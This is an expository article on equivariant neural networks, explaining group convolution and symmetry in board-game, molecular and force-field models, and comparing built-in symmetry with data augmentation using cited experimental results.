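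Dym and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid such jumps for rotations of two or more points in a plane, or three or more in space. They also discuss a simpler case that shows why, in which two numbers are equivalent if they differ by a whole number. The obvious standard form is the fractional part, which jumps from nearly 1 back to 0 at every whole number. Under any rule, the difference between a number x and its standard form is a whole number, so if the rule never jumped, that difference could not change as x rose from 0 to 1. The standard form of 1 would then be 1 more than the standard form of 0. But 0 and 1 are equivalent, so they must have the same standard form.

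Averaging over the whole group never introduces a discontinuity, but it can require far too much computation. Ten points have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a network that processes them as a list should give the same answer for each. Dym and colleagues show that an equally weighted average over fewer orders can't guarantee continuity here.

Their solution is to use a small number of versions of the input, with weights that change gradually. For rotations in a plane, a program could rotate the input to line up each point with the axis in turn, run the network on each version, and give more weight to the versions whose aligned point is far from the centre. When a point passes close to the centre, its version can change abruptly, but that version has almost no weight. For ten distinct points in space, 27 weighted versions are enough to handle every order in which the points could be listed.

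## Building the symmetry into the network

An ordinary convolutional network already has one symmetry built in, because it applies the same filters at every point of the board. If a pattern of stones moves two points to the right, so does each filter's response to it. Rotational symmetry is not built in, because a filter that responds strongly to one stone above another may respond only weakly to two stones side by side. The network then has to learn a second filter for them.

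Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, removed the need for the second filter by introducing the *group convolution*. This layer applies each filter in every orientation as well as at every position, using the same weights.

### Why the layer is equivariant

Let b(y) be 1 if there is a stone at point y and 0 if there isn't, and let w be the filter. Let g be a rotation followed by a shift, which together place the filter somewhere on the board. The layer's output for that placement is

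c(g) = Σ b(y) w(g⁻¹y)

where the sum runs over all points y, and g⁻¹y is the point of the filter that lies over y. If g can only be a shift, this is ordinary convolution. With four rotations, each filter produces four grids of numbers instead of one, and with reflections as well it produces eight.

Now turn the board by a rotation u, so that the new board is b′(y) = b(u⁻¹y). Writing y as uz gives

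c′(g) = Σ b(u⁻¹y) w(g⁻¹y) = Σ b(z) w(g⁻¹uz) = Σ b(z) w((u⁻¹g)⁻¹z) = c(u⁻¹g)

Every output for the turned board is therefore an output for the original board, moved to a new place and orientation. This holds for any weights, so the layer is equivariant before, during and after training.

The next layer takes these grids as its input. Its filters have a separate weight for each orientation, and the same substitution proves that this layer is equivariant too. Most networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which preserves equivariance because it acts on each number separately. A network can therefore have any number of these layers and remain equivariant.

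*Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) explains a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that is roughly the converse. Under broad conditions, a network whose layers are all equivariant must be convolutional in this general sense. A network can still be equivariant as a whole without equivariant layers, for example through orbit averaging.

### One filter in four directions

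Take a board of 3 by 3 points with stones at the centre and directly above it. The filter adds the value of a point to twice the value of the point above, counting points off the board as 0. Its three rotated versions use the neighbour to the right, below or to the left instead. These are the outputs, with slashes between the rows of each grid:

| Neighbour used | Original board | After a clockwise quarter turn |
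|---|---|---|
| Above | 0 1 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 1 1 / 0 2 2 |
| Right | 2 1 0 / 2 1 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 2 3 1 / 0 0 0 |
| Below | 0 3 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 / 0 1 1 / 0 0 0 |
| Left | 0 1 2 / 0 1 2 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 1 3 / 0 0 0 |

Turning the original "above" grid clockwise gives the "right" grid for the turned board. Likewise, "right" becomes "below", "below" becomes "left" and "left" becomes "above". In an ordinary network with only the "above" filter, the highest response would be 3 on the original board and 2 on the turned one.

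A game program needs a policy and a value from these grids. For the policy, it can keep the largest of the four numbers at each point. This gives 2 3 2 / 2 3 2 / 0 2 0 for the original board and 0 2 2 / 2 3 3 / 0 2 2 for the turned one. The second grid is the first turned clockwise, so scores for moves at each point would turn with the board. For the value, the program can then add up the whole grid. The total is 16 for both boards, so it is invariant.

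*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a similar division in KataGo's output layers. The program scores moves with the same weights at every point on the board. It calculates the position's value from features pooled over the whole board, and it scores passing the same way because a pass has no location. These layers would preserve rotation symmetry if the layers below had it, but KataGo's ordinary filters don't provide it.

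Chess and draughts need an extra step because their moves have a direction. AlphaZero's chess policy has 73 grids, each for one kind of move, such as two squares north-east. Reflecting the grids left to right moves the starting square correctly but leaves the direction unchanged. In *Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games*, Carroll (2020) solves this by also swapping the grids for mirror-image moves, such as two squares north-east and two squares north-west.

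It matters when the network discards orientation. Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits turned by random angles, using networks with about the same number of weights:

| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 5.03% |
| Four rotations, pooled after every layer | 3.21% |
| Four rotations, pooled only near the end | 2.28% |

A digit's identity depends on how its strokes are arranged. If a layer detects two strokes but does not encode their orientations, later layers can less easily distinguish parallel strokes from a corner.

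### Continuous rotations, sets, graphs and molecules

Cohen and Welling's method works only for groups with separate steps, such as quarter turns. For rotation by any angle, networks can use *steerable filters*, whose rotated versions are all mixtures of a few basic ones. For example, suppose one filter measures how brightness changes from left to right and another how it changes from bottom to top. If their responses are p and q, the change in the direction at angle θ is

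p cos θ + q sin θ

The network stores only p and q but can calculate the response at every angle. The pair behaves like an arrow that turns with the image, so the network can't replace negative numbers with zero. That would change the arrow (1, −1) to (1, 0) but leave (1, 1), the same arrow after a quarter turn, unchanged. Scaling an arrow according to its length avoids this problem. With suitable layers, the guarantee holds at every angle for a continuous image, but only approximately for one made of pixels.

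Other data have no natural order. A network that receives a list of points from a scanner should give the same answer however the list is arranged. For a layer with one number per item, Pacini, Santin and colleagues (2025), in *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks*, give the only possible form. Each input vᵢ becomes

a·vᵢ + b·(sum of all the inputs) + c

with the same three weights a, b and c for every item. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, the list (1, 0, 3) becomes (6, 4, 10), and the reordered list (3, 1, 0) becomes (10, 6, 4). *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) uses layers of this general type for problems in game theory. If someone renumbers a player's possible actions, the predicted equilibrium changes only in its numbering.

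Graph networks apply this idea to connected items. Each node adds up messages from its neighbours, all computed with the same weights, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the outputs. Unlike the set layer, a graph network treats two nodes alike only if their connections match.

A molecule can be represented as a graph whose atoms have positions in space. Shifts, rotations and reflections leave the distances between atoms unchanged, so a network that uses only distances predicts an invariant energy. To predict forces, the network can take the arrows from an atom to its neighbours, multiply each by a number calculated from the distances, and add them up. The arrows turn with the molecule, so the predicted force does too. This works at any angle because there is no grid. However, a network that uses only distances must give mirror-image molecules the same answer, so it can't learn that the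 two mirror-image forms of carvone smell different. A network for that task should give the same output when a molecule is rotated, but be able to give a different one when it is reflected.

According to Lawrence and colleagues, equivariant networks often outperform other designs in fields including materials science, robotics, drug discovery and fluid dynamics.

### Edges, skipped points and computing cost

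The proof that group convolution respects a symmetry assumes that the transformation maps the board onto itself. Rotations about the centre do, but shifts move some stones off the edge. A network with these layers can therefore respect a Go board's rotations exactly and its shifts only approximately. This suits Go because a stone in the corner has fewer liberties than one in the middle.

Networks usually treat points beyond the edge of the board as zeros, which can make them look like empty points. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) added an input grid that marks where the board ends. Their network predicted the expert's move about equally often with the grid (36.77%) and without it (36.81%), but it ranked the expert's move slightly higher on average with the grid. The grid doesn't break the rotation symmetry, because rotating the board by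 90 degrees leaves the border unchanged.

A layer that skips points can break the symmetry. If it keeps every second column of a chessboard (a, c, e and g), then after a left-right reflection those columns contain what used to be on h, f, d and b, so the layer keeps different information. On a Go board, a layer can keep lines 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 without this problem, because a reflection maps that set of lines to itself. Combining neighbouring lines in pairs works on a chessboard but leaves one line over on a Go board. Many Go networks avoid the problem by keeping all 361 points in every layer, as the network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) does.

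Rounding causes only tiny violations. Carroll ran equivariant networks on random inputs for several groups of rotations and reflections, and no output differed from its counterpart by more than 10⁻¹³.

The extra memory and computation are a more serious drawback. Suppose an ordinary layer takes K grids as input and produces K. With four rotations, Cohen and Welling keep the number of weights the same by using K/2 filters. These produce 2K grids, which need twice the memory. Each filter is applied to 2K input grids in four orientations, so the layer does four times as many multiplications. With all eight symmetries, it needs about 2.8 times the memory and eight times the multiplications. Cohen and Welling describe the overhead as negligible, but they are referring to the work of turning the filters, not to the larger convolution that follows.

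Carroll's draughts networks had only one reflection built in, so this calculation suggests they needed twice as many multiplications. They took 20% to 80% longer to train than ordinary networks with the same number of weights. But training time hardly depended on network size, so something other than the multiplications, such as loading the data, may have limited the speed.

### What small networks can't compute

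A symmetry constraint can make a small network worse even when the symmetry is correct. Suppose the right answer is |x| for numbers between −1 and 1, so x and −x have the same answer. A network with one hidden unit can output max(0, x), which is right for positive numbers and wrong for negative ones. If x is evenly distributed, its mean squared error is 1/6. The only invariant network of this kind outputs 0 everywhere and has an error of 1/3. With a second unit, the network can be both invariant and exactly right, because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|.

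*Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same thing can happen with a group of symmetries in two dimensions. Each hidden unit creates a fold in the network's output, and a symmetric output must contain every mirrored or rotated copy of that fold.

They also prove that a larger network can make up for the loss. If the correct answer is invariant and all versions of an input are equally common, multiplying the number of hidden units by the number of transformations is enough. For Go, that means eight times as many units. This works because orbit averaging a two-layer network over the eight orientations produces another two-layer network with eight copies of each unit. Chen and colleagues find that the enlarged network is less able to fit noise than the original because the copies share weights. These results cover only two-layer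 networks, and a deep Go network may need far fewer than eight times the units.

Pacini and colleagues show that common set networks with a single hidden layer can't approximate every function of a set, however wide they are. This is surprising because the same networks can tell any two different sets apart. Earlier proofs show that adding one more layer removes the limit.

Some graph networks can't distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two separate rings of three. In both graphs, every node has two identical neighbours, so simple message passing gives every node the same number at every step. Both graphs have six nodes, so their totals are also the same, however many layers the network has. *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks* (2024) proves more generally that adding layers helps an equivariant network distinguish inputs only up to a certain depth.

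### Choosing between equal moves

On an empty Go board, an equivariant policy must give the four star points near the corners equal probabilities, so none can get more than 25%. This causes little trouble, because the program can choose one at random. But an equivariant network that had to output the coordinates of a single move would have to choose the centre, because a quarter turn leaves the empty board unchanged and so must leave the move unchanged too.

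*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) states the general rule that the output must have at least as much symmetry as the input. The paper distinguishes two reasons why training examples might break this rule. The task may lack the symmetry, in which case building it in prevents the network from learning the right answer. Or the task may be symmetric but have several equally good answers, like the four star points, with each example recording only one of them.

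When there are several good answers, the network can use an extra input to choose between them. The program could mark one corner of the board at random, and the network could learn to play near the mark. Turning the board and the mark together would still turn the move in the same way. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) points out that such a network keeps the proven advantages of equivariance on new data, as long as it is equivariant to the input and the mark together.

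*Equivariant MuZero* (2023) adapts MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model of its environment, to make it equivariant under four rotations. The paper proves that if all the program's networks are equivariant, rotating its environment rotates its choices in the same way. In practice, a search that breaks ties between equal moves by taking the first on a list could still choose differently on a rotated board, much as move order affects Stockfish's scores.

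### Allowing some asymmetry

Exact symmetry can be too strict for real data. *Symmetry From Scratch* (2024) warns that noise or outside influences can make a system less symmetric than the network, which then fits the data poorly. King and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a tropical cyclone will intensify rapidly. A small rotation of the storm's image shouldn't matter much, but a large one might, because a storm's movement makes it lopsided in a way that can inform the prediction.

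King and colleagues' network keeps some information about orientation when it pools. Suppose it applies a filter in 12 orientations, 30 degrees apart. It could take the largest response among 0, 30 and 60 degrees, another among 90, 120 and 150, and so on, giving four numbers, whereas taking the largest of all 12 responses would discard the orientation. A quarter turn of the image moves the four numbers round by one place, so the symmetry under quarter turns remains exact. A smaller turn changes them only gradually. King and colleagues prove a limit on how much each pooled number can change, and this limit grows with the size of the transformation. When there was little training data, their network did better in experiments on artificial data than ordinary convolutional networks trained on rotated examples.

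Another approach starts with too much symmetry and removes some. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) adds a fixed extra input to a highly symmetric network, which then only has to respect the transformations that leave this input unchanged. For chess, an engineer could start with a network that respects all eight symmetries of the board and add a grid that marks the home row of the player to move. A left-right reflection is the only change to the board that leaves the marked row in place, so the network could learn that pawns move forward. Blanking the grid would restore all eight symmetries, and comparing the outputs with and without the mark would show how far the network departs from them. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) also relaxes symmetry through the input, by encoding the position of each part.

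The left-right guarantee would do no harm while castling is still possible, as long as the network's input includes castling rights. Reflecting such a position puts a king with the right to castle on d1. This can't happen in ordinary chess, so the network's answer for the reflected position doesn't matter. The guarantee would cause errors in Chess960, where a king on d1 can have the right to castle.

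### Tests in board games

Go programmers built symmetry into networks long before group convolution. Maddison and colleagues trace the idea to a small network from 1994. Like Clark and Storkey, they tried a stricter method that makes each filter symmetric in itself. A 3 by 3 filter then has three different weights instead of nine: one for the centre, one for the four sides and one for the four corners. These are the results for predicting experts' moves:

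| Network | Ordinary filters | Symmetric filters |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey, 5 layers | 34.95% | 36.77% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 6 layers | 49.6% | 49.4% |

The gain disappeared in the largest of these networks, possibly because a symmetric filter responds the same way to a stone above a point and a stone beside it, so each layer loses information about direction. These results don't show that group convolution would fail in a large network, because it keeps this information. The filters may also have helped less because Maddison and colleagues trained on randomly rotated boards, whereas Clark and Storkey used symmetric filters in place of augmentation.

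In *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks*, submitted to a journal in 2009 but not accepted, Blair describes a more flexible design that allows five types of hidden unit, which differ in how they respond to rotations and reflections. One type never changes, as with a symmetric filter. Another reverses its sign after a quarter turn, and a third consists of two units that exchange values, sometimes with a change of sign. Blair's network used four of these types and had only 714 adjustable weights. It learned from 860,000 games against itself on a 9 by 9 board and could then play on a board of any size. Later versions tended to beat earlier ones, though the improvement was uneven. Blair didn't compare the network with one that lacked the symmetry.

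Carroll compared equivariant and ordinary ten-layer networks of many sizes on draughts, using nearly a million positions from tournament games. With the same number of weights, the equivariant networks predicted the next move in new positions more accurately. Their advantage was smaller on the training positions, so part of the benefit came from less overfitting.

Equivalent positions can't explain this gain, because left-right reflection isn't a symmetry of draughts on an 8 by 8 board. The game uses only the dark squares, and the reflection moves every piece to a light one, such as from a1 to h1. The network's built-in symmetry therefore pairs each real position with one that can't occur. But small patterns do recur in mirrored form. Reflecting across column d, instead of the middle of the board, moves a piece from c3 to e3, which is also a dark square. The shared weights probably helped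 the network learn both forms of such patterns. Cohen and Welling similarly found that rotated filters improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, in which objects are usually upright.

Carroll also tried a graph network in which squares were nodes and possible moves were connections. It predicted only about 5.3% of moves, fewer than choosing a legal move at random would. To capture a piece in draughts, a player jumps over it to the empty square directly behind. Carroll suggests that the graph made it hard for the network to identify that square. The connections distinguished forwards from backwards but not left from right, so the network had more symmetry than the game.

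Carroll describes move prediction as a measure of playing strength, but the networks didn't play any games. Clark and Storkey's smaller symmetric network won about 70% of its games against GNU Go, an older program, but they didn't test the version with ordinary filters against it. So none of these experiments shows how much stronger an equivariant network plays than an otherwise identical ordinary one.

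Game programmers have known about group convolution since at least February 2018, when Jonathan Roy asked on the Computer-go mailing list whether anyone had used equivariant networks in a Go program. One reply suggested another paper on the subject but gave no results from Go. Simpler methods are still in use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) averages over symmetric positions in Connect Four and Hex, and uses random rotations and reflections during training for Othello and 9 by 9 Go.

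## Choosing between built-in symmetry and augmentation

Without head-to-head results from board games, the best evidence for choosing between built-in symmetry and augmentation comes from physics and chemistry. Molecules are the main practical case. Using quantum mechanics to calculate how atoms behave is slow, so chemists train networks called *force fields* to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each one. Rotating the whole arrangement should leave the predicted energy unchanged and rotate the predicted forces in the same way. For years, nearly all the leading force fields had this symmetry built in, but some of the best now learn it from rotated examples.

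Lawrence and colleagues show that if a linear model is fitted by least squares, training on every transformed copy of every example gives exactly the same result as allowing only symmetric models. This doesn't directly apply to neural networks, which aren't linear and usually train on only a sample of the copies.

### The best case for each

An equivariant architecture makes the same size of error in every orientation, including those missing from its training data. Suppose the correct output for an input x is y, and g is a rotation that should turn the output too. The error on the rotated input is

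‖f(gx) − gy‖ = ‖g(f(x) − y)‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖

The first step uses equivariance, and the second uses the fact that rotating an arrow doesn't change its length. Neither step depends on the network's weights.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Hongbo Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for networks that predict what a physical system will do next, and tests it in experiments small enough for a laptop. The networks trained on a limited range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees. On the worst orientation outside that range, the median error of ordinary networks was 12.7 times as large as within it in two dimensions, and 17.2 times as large in three. For equivariant networks the ratio was 1.00.

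Those ordinary networks were trained without augmentation, which makes them a weak baseline. When Wang trained them on rotations from the whole group, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. The equivariant networks also had no advantage on the orientations used in training. In three dimensions, their squared error was about 43% of the error from predicting no change, so they were equally mediocre in every orientation. The proof is short and easy to check, but the measured ratios come from small experiments and may not apply to large models.

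Augmentation works with any architecture, so an engineer can choose the one that runs fastest on existing hardware. It also lets the network fit patterns that a constrained network of the same size can't represent. However, the network has to use some of its training to learn the symmetry, and learns it only approximately. With enough data and training, these drawbacks might become negligible.

### Does scale remove the advantage?

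Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran the most carefully matched comparison. They simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fell and collided. Given the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, a network had to predict their positions at the next. They compared a standard transformer with one that had built-in symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts but was otherwise as similar as possible. Both networks ignored the order of their inputs and had to move each object as a rigid whole, so even the standard transformer had a good deal of structure built in.

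With few distinct examples, the equivariant network was much more accurate. Augmentation closed this gap when training went through the examples thousands of times. When every training example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

Brehmer and colleagues then gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the amount of computation. If C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the lowest errors they could expect were

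ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's. The exponents are too close to tell apart statistically, so the results don't clearly show that the advantage shrinks with scale. According to the first formula, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

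Much of that advantage could disappear in practice. Training runs with the same number of operations differed in duration by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant network's many small operations used the hardware inefficiently. Better software could reduce this slowdown. The experiment also covered only one task, and its largest training run used about a millionth as much computation as training the largest language models of the time.

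A fair comparison must also test each network at its own best size. In these experiments, with ten times as much computation, the ordinary network did best when it was made about twice as large and trained on five times as much data, whereas the equivariant network did best when it was made nearly five times as large and trained on twice as much data. Testing both at one fixed size could therefore favour either network.

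Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, report that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of force field on up to 34 million examples of molecules. For each kind, the error fell in proportion to C^−γ, so a larger γ means faster improvement:

| Network | Rotation symmetry built in? | What it works with | γ | Fall in error from ten times the computation |
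|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No | Arrows between atoms | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Yes | Distances and arrows | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Yes | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Yes | More detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 60% |

The order was the same when they measured training time instead of operations, so slow equivariant layers don't undo this result.

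They also tried to help the plain network learn the symmetry. Training on five extra rotated copies of each molecule made every step take six times as much computation and left γ unchanged. Averaging predictions over rotations after training reduced the error by a constant factor, and the benefit soon levelled off as they added rotations. When they trained the plain network for 100 passes on 1% of the data, it eventually overfitted unless they used augmentation, which returned γ to about 0.14. Augmentation made up for the shortage of data but didn't make the network improve faster with computation.

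Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that engineers shouldn't leave a network to learn a basic symmetry by itself. Their results support this less strongly than the table suggests, because a richer description of the geometry seems to matter more than the symmetry itself. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotation symmetry built in, so the symmetry can't explain the differences among them. γ rises by only 0.03 from the plain network to EGNN, but by 0.23 from EGNN to eSEN. Giving eSEN finer directional patterns also raised γ, though eSEN has the symmetry either way.

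The plain network may also have been a weak example of its kind. It got worse with more layers, and the comparison left out standard transformers because training them was unstable.

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger example of a model without built-in rotation symmetry. Its force field, PET, is a transformer whose largest version has 730 million weights. PET scored 0.924 on Matbench Discovery, which tests how well models identify stable materials, and eSEN scored 0.925. On a measure that depends on how atoms vibrate in crystals, PET had the lowest error of the five models compared (0.119, against 0.170 for eSEN). A smaller PET, tested on a separate set of molecules, had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five.

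For the molecules, PET trained for three times as many passes through the data as eSEN. Each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same. For the materials, they also averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations, though this noticeably changed only one of the measures. PET and eSEN differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, but it shows that a force field can be among the best without built-in rotational symmetry.

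Gruver and colleagues found that model size, the amount of data and the training method could matter more than architecture for how well an image classifier learned a symmetry. Overall, the evidence supports neither the claim that scale makes built-in symmetry pointless nor the claim that it always makes such symmetry more valuable.

### How many examples a symmetry saves

In theory, a symmetry with n versions of every input cuts the number of training examples a network needs by a factor of about n. Adly (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, using networks of only 1,185 weights. Each input was a point in a flat ring. The ring had n sectors labelled 1, with sectors labelled 0 between them, so rotating it by 1/n of a circle changed no labels. Adly looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

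For n = 12, the equivariant network needed 400 examples and the ordinary one 6,400, a 16-fold saving that is close to the predicted 12-fold. But in a repeat with new random seeds, the equivariant network needed 1,600 examples. Across all values of n, Adly estimated how fast the saving grows, where 1 means that doubling n doubles the saving. The estimate was 1.28 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 1.72), and a repeat with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82. These results are too uncertain to confirm the theory. Adly, an independent researcher, calls the study exploratory and chose this measure after seeing the first results.

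Adly also built a network with a false symmetry, which averaged over the same number of rotations as the correct network but turned each by only 0.7 of the correct angle. The study's clearest result is that the number of examples this network needed grew much faster with n than it did for the correct network. The false-symmetry network probably did worse than the unconstrained network too, though the confidence interval includes the opposite result.

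In the repeat, the augmented network needed 3,200 examples for n = 3, while the equivariant network needed 50. The augmented network did not reach 80% accuracy for any larger n. But when Adly averaged the augmented network's outputs over the rotations at test time, it matched the equivariant network exactly, even in its accuracy after each pass through the data.

We can't conclude much about ordinary augmentation from this, because Adly averaged the network's scores for all the rotated copies before calculating the training error. Suppose two copies of a point in class 1 get scores of +5 and −1, where a positive score means class 1. The average is +2, so the answer counts as correct during training, even though the second copy alone would be mislabelled. Ordinary augmentation would penalise the −1. Adly's augmented network was the equivariant network with its averaging step removed after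 training, so restoring that step was bound to give the same results.

Lawrence and colleagues show that the opposite mismatch, averaging only at test time, can also cause large errors when the data have a preferred orientation. Suppose the correct answer is a feature u that rotation doesn't change, and another feature v nearly equals u in the usual orientation but averages to zero over all orientations. Ordinary training might settle on 6u − 5v, which is close to u on the training data. Averaging over orientations removes v and leaves 6u, which is six times too large. For a linear model with more examples than features, the expected error after such averaging has no upper limit, although augmentation would have reduced the error. So it is safer to average a network that was trained on transformed examples.

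### Why AlphaFold 3 dropped its built-in symmetry

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes, attached a small set of axes to each building block of a protein and used them to handle rotations exactly. AlphaFold 3 does not use these axes. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how its last stage starts from random atom positions and repeatedly removes noise to produce a structure. During training, the program randomly rotates and shifts the structures.

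They say they made the change because removing most of the complexity from the corresponding stage of AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only modestly, and because the old axes were awkward for the drugs, ions and other molecules that AlphaFold 3 also had to handle. These reasons concern simplicity and generality, and don't imply that symmetry made predictions worse. AlphaFold 3 predicts protein complexes more accurately than its predecessor, but so much else changed that we can't tell how much dropping the symmetry contributed.

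AlphaFold 3 is also an easy case for learned symmetry. Most of its network handles relationships between pairs of building blocks or atoms, and only the last stage handles positions in space. Users don't care which way a predicted structure faces, so a slight preference for one direction does no harm if the shape is right.

The difference between a molecule's mirror-image forms matters, as with carvone. Abramson and colleagues run the program from several random starting points to make sure it produces the correct form. Building in rotational symmetry alone wouldn't guarantee this.

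Santos-Escriche and colleagues list several later models that also rely on augmentation, including TransIP and TABASCO. Their list shows that augmentation has become popular, but not that it would outperform built-in symmetry in a controlled comparison.

### When small symmetry errors matter in a simulation

In a good force field, the symmetry error is usually a small part of the total. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how much the predictions of a version of PET changed as they rotated each structure. The median symmetry error was 10% of the total error for energy and 31% for forces. As shown earlier, the squares of the symmetry error and the remaining error add up to the square of the total, so removing the symmetry error by averaging over rotations would reduce a typical force error by only about 5%.

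The force figure is for forces the network predicts directly. A program can instead calculate forces from how the energy changes when atoms move, which makes them as symmetric as the energy. Forces calculated this way also conserve energy, but direct prediction is two to three times as fast.

A small error could still build up in a simulation, where each step starts from the result of the last. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti tested this with an earlier version of PET in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (2024). They trained it on 1,593 arrangements of liquid water, giving each a new random orientation on every pass. They then compared simulations that used the network's raw predictions with simulations that averaged its predictions over 36 rotations and reflections.

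In a simulation of 512 molecules of liquid water, the averaging made no measurable difference. The molecules didn't favour any direction, and their arrangement and movement were the same with and without it, within statistical error. In ice, which was not in the training data, averaging changed the forces by about 0.1% or less. The energies of different arrangements of ice differ by only about 0.3 units per molecule, but the symmetry error in these differences was smaller, at about 0.02 units.

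The result was different for a single water molecule in empty space. With nothing acting on it, its angular momentum should stay constant, but the network's predicted forces twisted it slightly, so the direction of the angular momentum slowly drifted. Averaging greatly slowed the drift. The lone molecule was very unlike the training data, and its behaviour depended on a quantity that should have been exactly conserved.

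Bigi and colleagues later found a larger effect in titanium. Relaxing a crystal means moving its atoms until the forces on them vanish. Titanium's body-centred cubic form is unstable at low temperature, but its symmetry makes the forces cancel, like those on a pencil balanced on its tip. An exactly symmetric force field therefore leaves the atoms in place. PET's slight asymmetry upset the balance and the crystal changed into a different structure, while the atoms in titanium's stable form barely moved.

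The asymmetry was partly useful, because it led PET away from an unstable structure that an exactly symmetric program would have kept. But it would mislead a chemist who wanted to study the cubic form. Averaging over rotations and reflections only delayed the collapse, while removing the part of each force that broke the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

Bigi and colleagues also relaxed 256,963 other materials and checked whether software still recognised each crystal's original symmetry. Å stands for ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre:

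| How PET obtained the forces | Symmetry kept, within 0.01 Å | Symmetry kept, within 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| From the energy | 70% | 88% |
| Directly | 16% | 81% |

The large difference between 16% and 81% indicates that most of the distortions were tiny. They could still cause trouble in an automated study, because software that detects the wrong symmetry may plan the next calculation differently.

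*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tested whether 64 force fields follow rules that any physically correct force field must obey. It scores a deviation d from a rule as e^(−d/λ), where 1 is perfect and λ sets how strict the test is. Most of the force fields with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98 for rotations, while PET and two other families without it scored close to 0.

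Those low scores look worse than they are because the symmetry tests use a λ of 0.001, so a deviation of only 0.005 scores less than 0.01. The PET model trained on the most materials data scored nearly 0 for rotations but above 0.9 on eight of the 14 tests. Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest training such models on more rotated copies rather than ruling them out. PET's developers already use random rotations, though, so more copies may bring only gradual improvement.

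Built-in symmetry needs testing too, because an architecture guarantees only the symmetries that the engineer chose, and only if the code is correct. In the same comparison, an eSEN model scored 0.98 for rotations but 0.04 for reflections, because its architecture enforces only rotations. Another force field, M3GNet, sometimes gave different results for two equivalent descriptions of the same crystal, although its design should have prevented this. The likely cause is a fault in how the software finds neighbouring atoms.

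When a model learns rotational symmetry rather than having it built in, a simulation can reduce the resulting errors as it runs. Langer and colleagues applied the 36-fold average only at every tenth step, which reduced the network runs from 36 per step to an average of fewer than five. A simulation can also use a new random orientation at each step, much as AlphaGo Zero did in its search. This needs no extra network runs but adds a little noise, which gentle temperature control can compensate for. Langer and colleagues warn that no amount of testing can rule out rare inputs on which a model with learned symmetry is badly wrong.

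### What should decide the choice

The size of the group matters because augmentation has to cover it. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many copies of an example a force field would need to learn each symmetry to a precision of about 0.1 Å:

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Reflection through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifts of a repeating cell 10 Å wide | About 1,000,000 |
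| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

The figure for rotation is based on an atom 4 Å from the centre. Rotation can move it anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4², or about 201 Å², and each patch of 0.1 by 0.1 Å needs one copy. The figure is probably too low because it ignores rotations around the line from the centre to that atom, which could multiply the number by up to 250. However, similar groups of atoms appear at many angles in a large dataset, so the network gets many of these copies without augmentation.

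These estimates explain why nearly all modern force fields build in shifts and reordering, while their designers disagree about whether to build in rotations. Go's eight symmetries and the left-right reflection of chess are among the easiest to handle, because an engineer can include every version in training or average over all of them. A board-game program therefore has less to gain from an equivariant architecture than a force field does.

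The symmetry also has to hold closely enough in the data. In particle physics, a collision may be symmetric in theory, but a real detector doesn't respond equally in every direction. Nabat, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning broken symmetries with approximate invariance* that augmentation and equivariant networks can both constrain a model too much in such cases. Augmentation keeps its flexibility only if the engineer limits it to transformations that preserve the correct answer.

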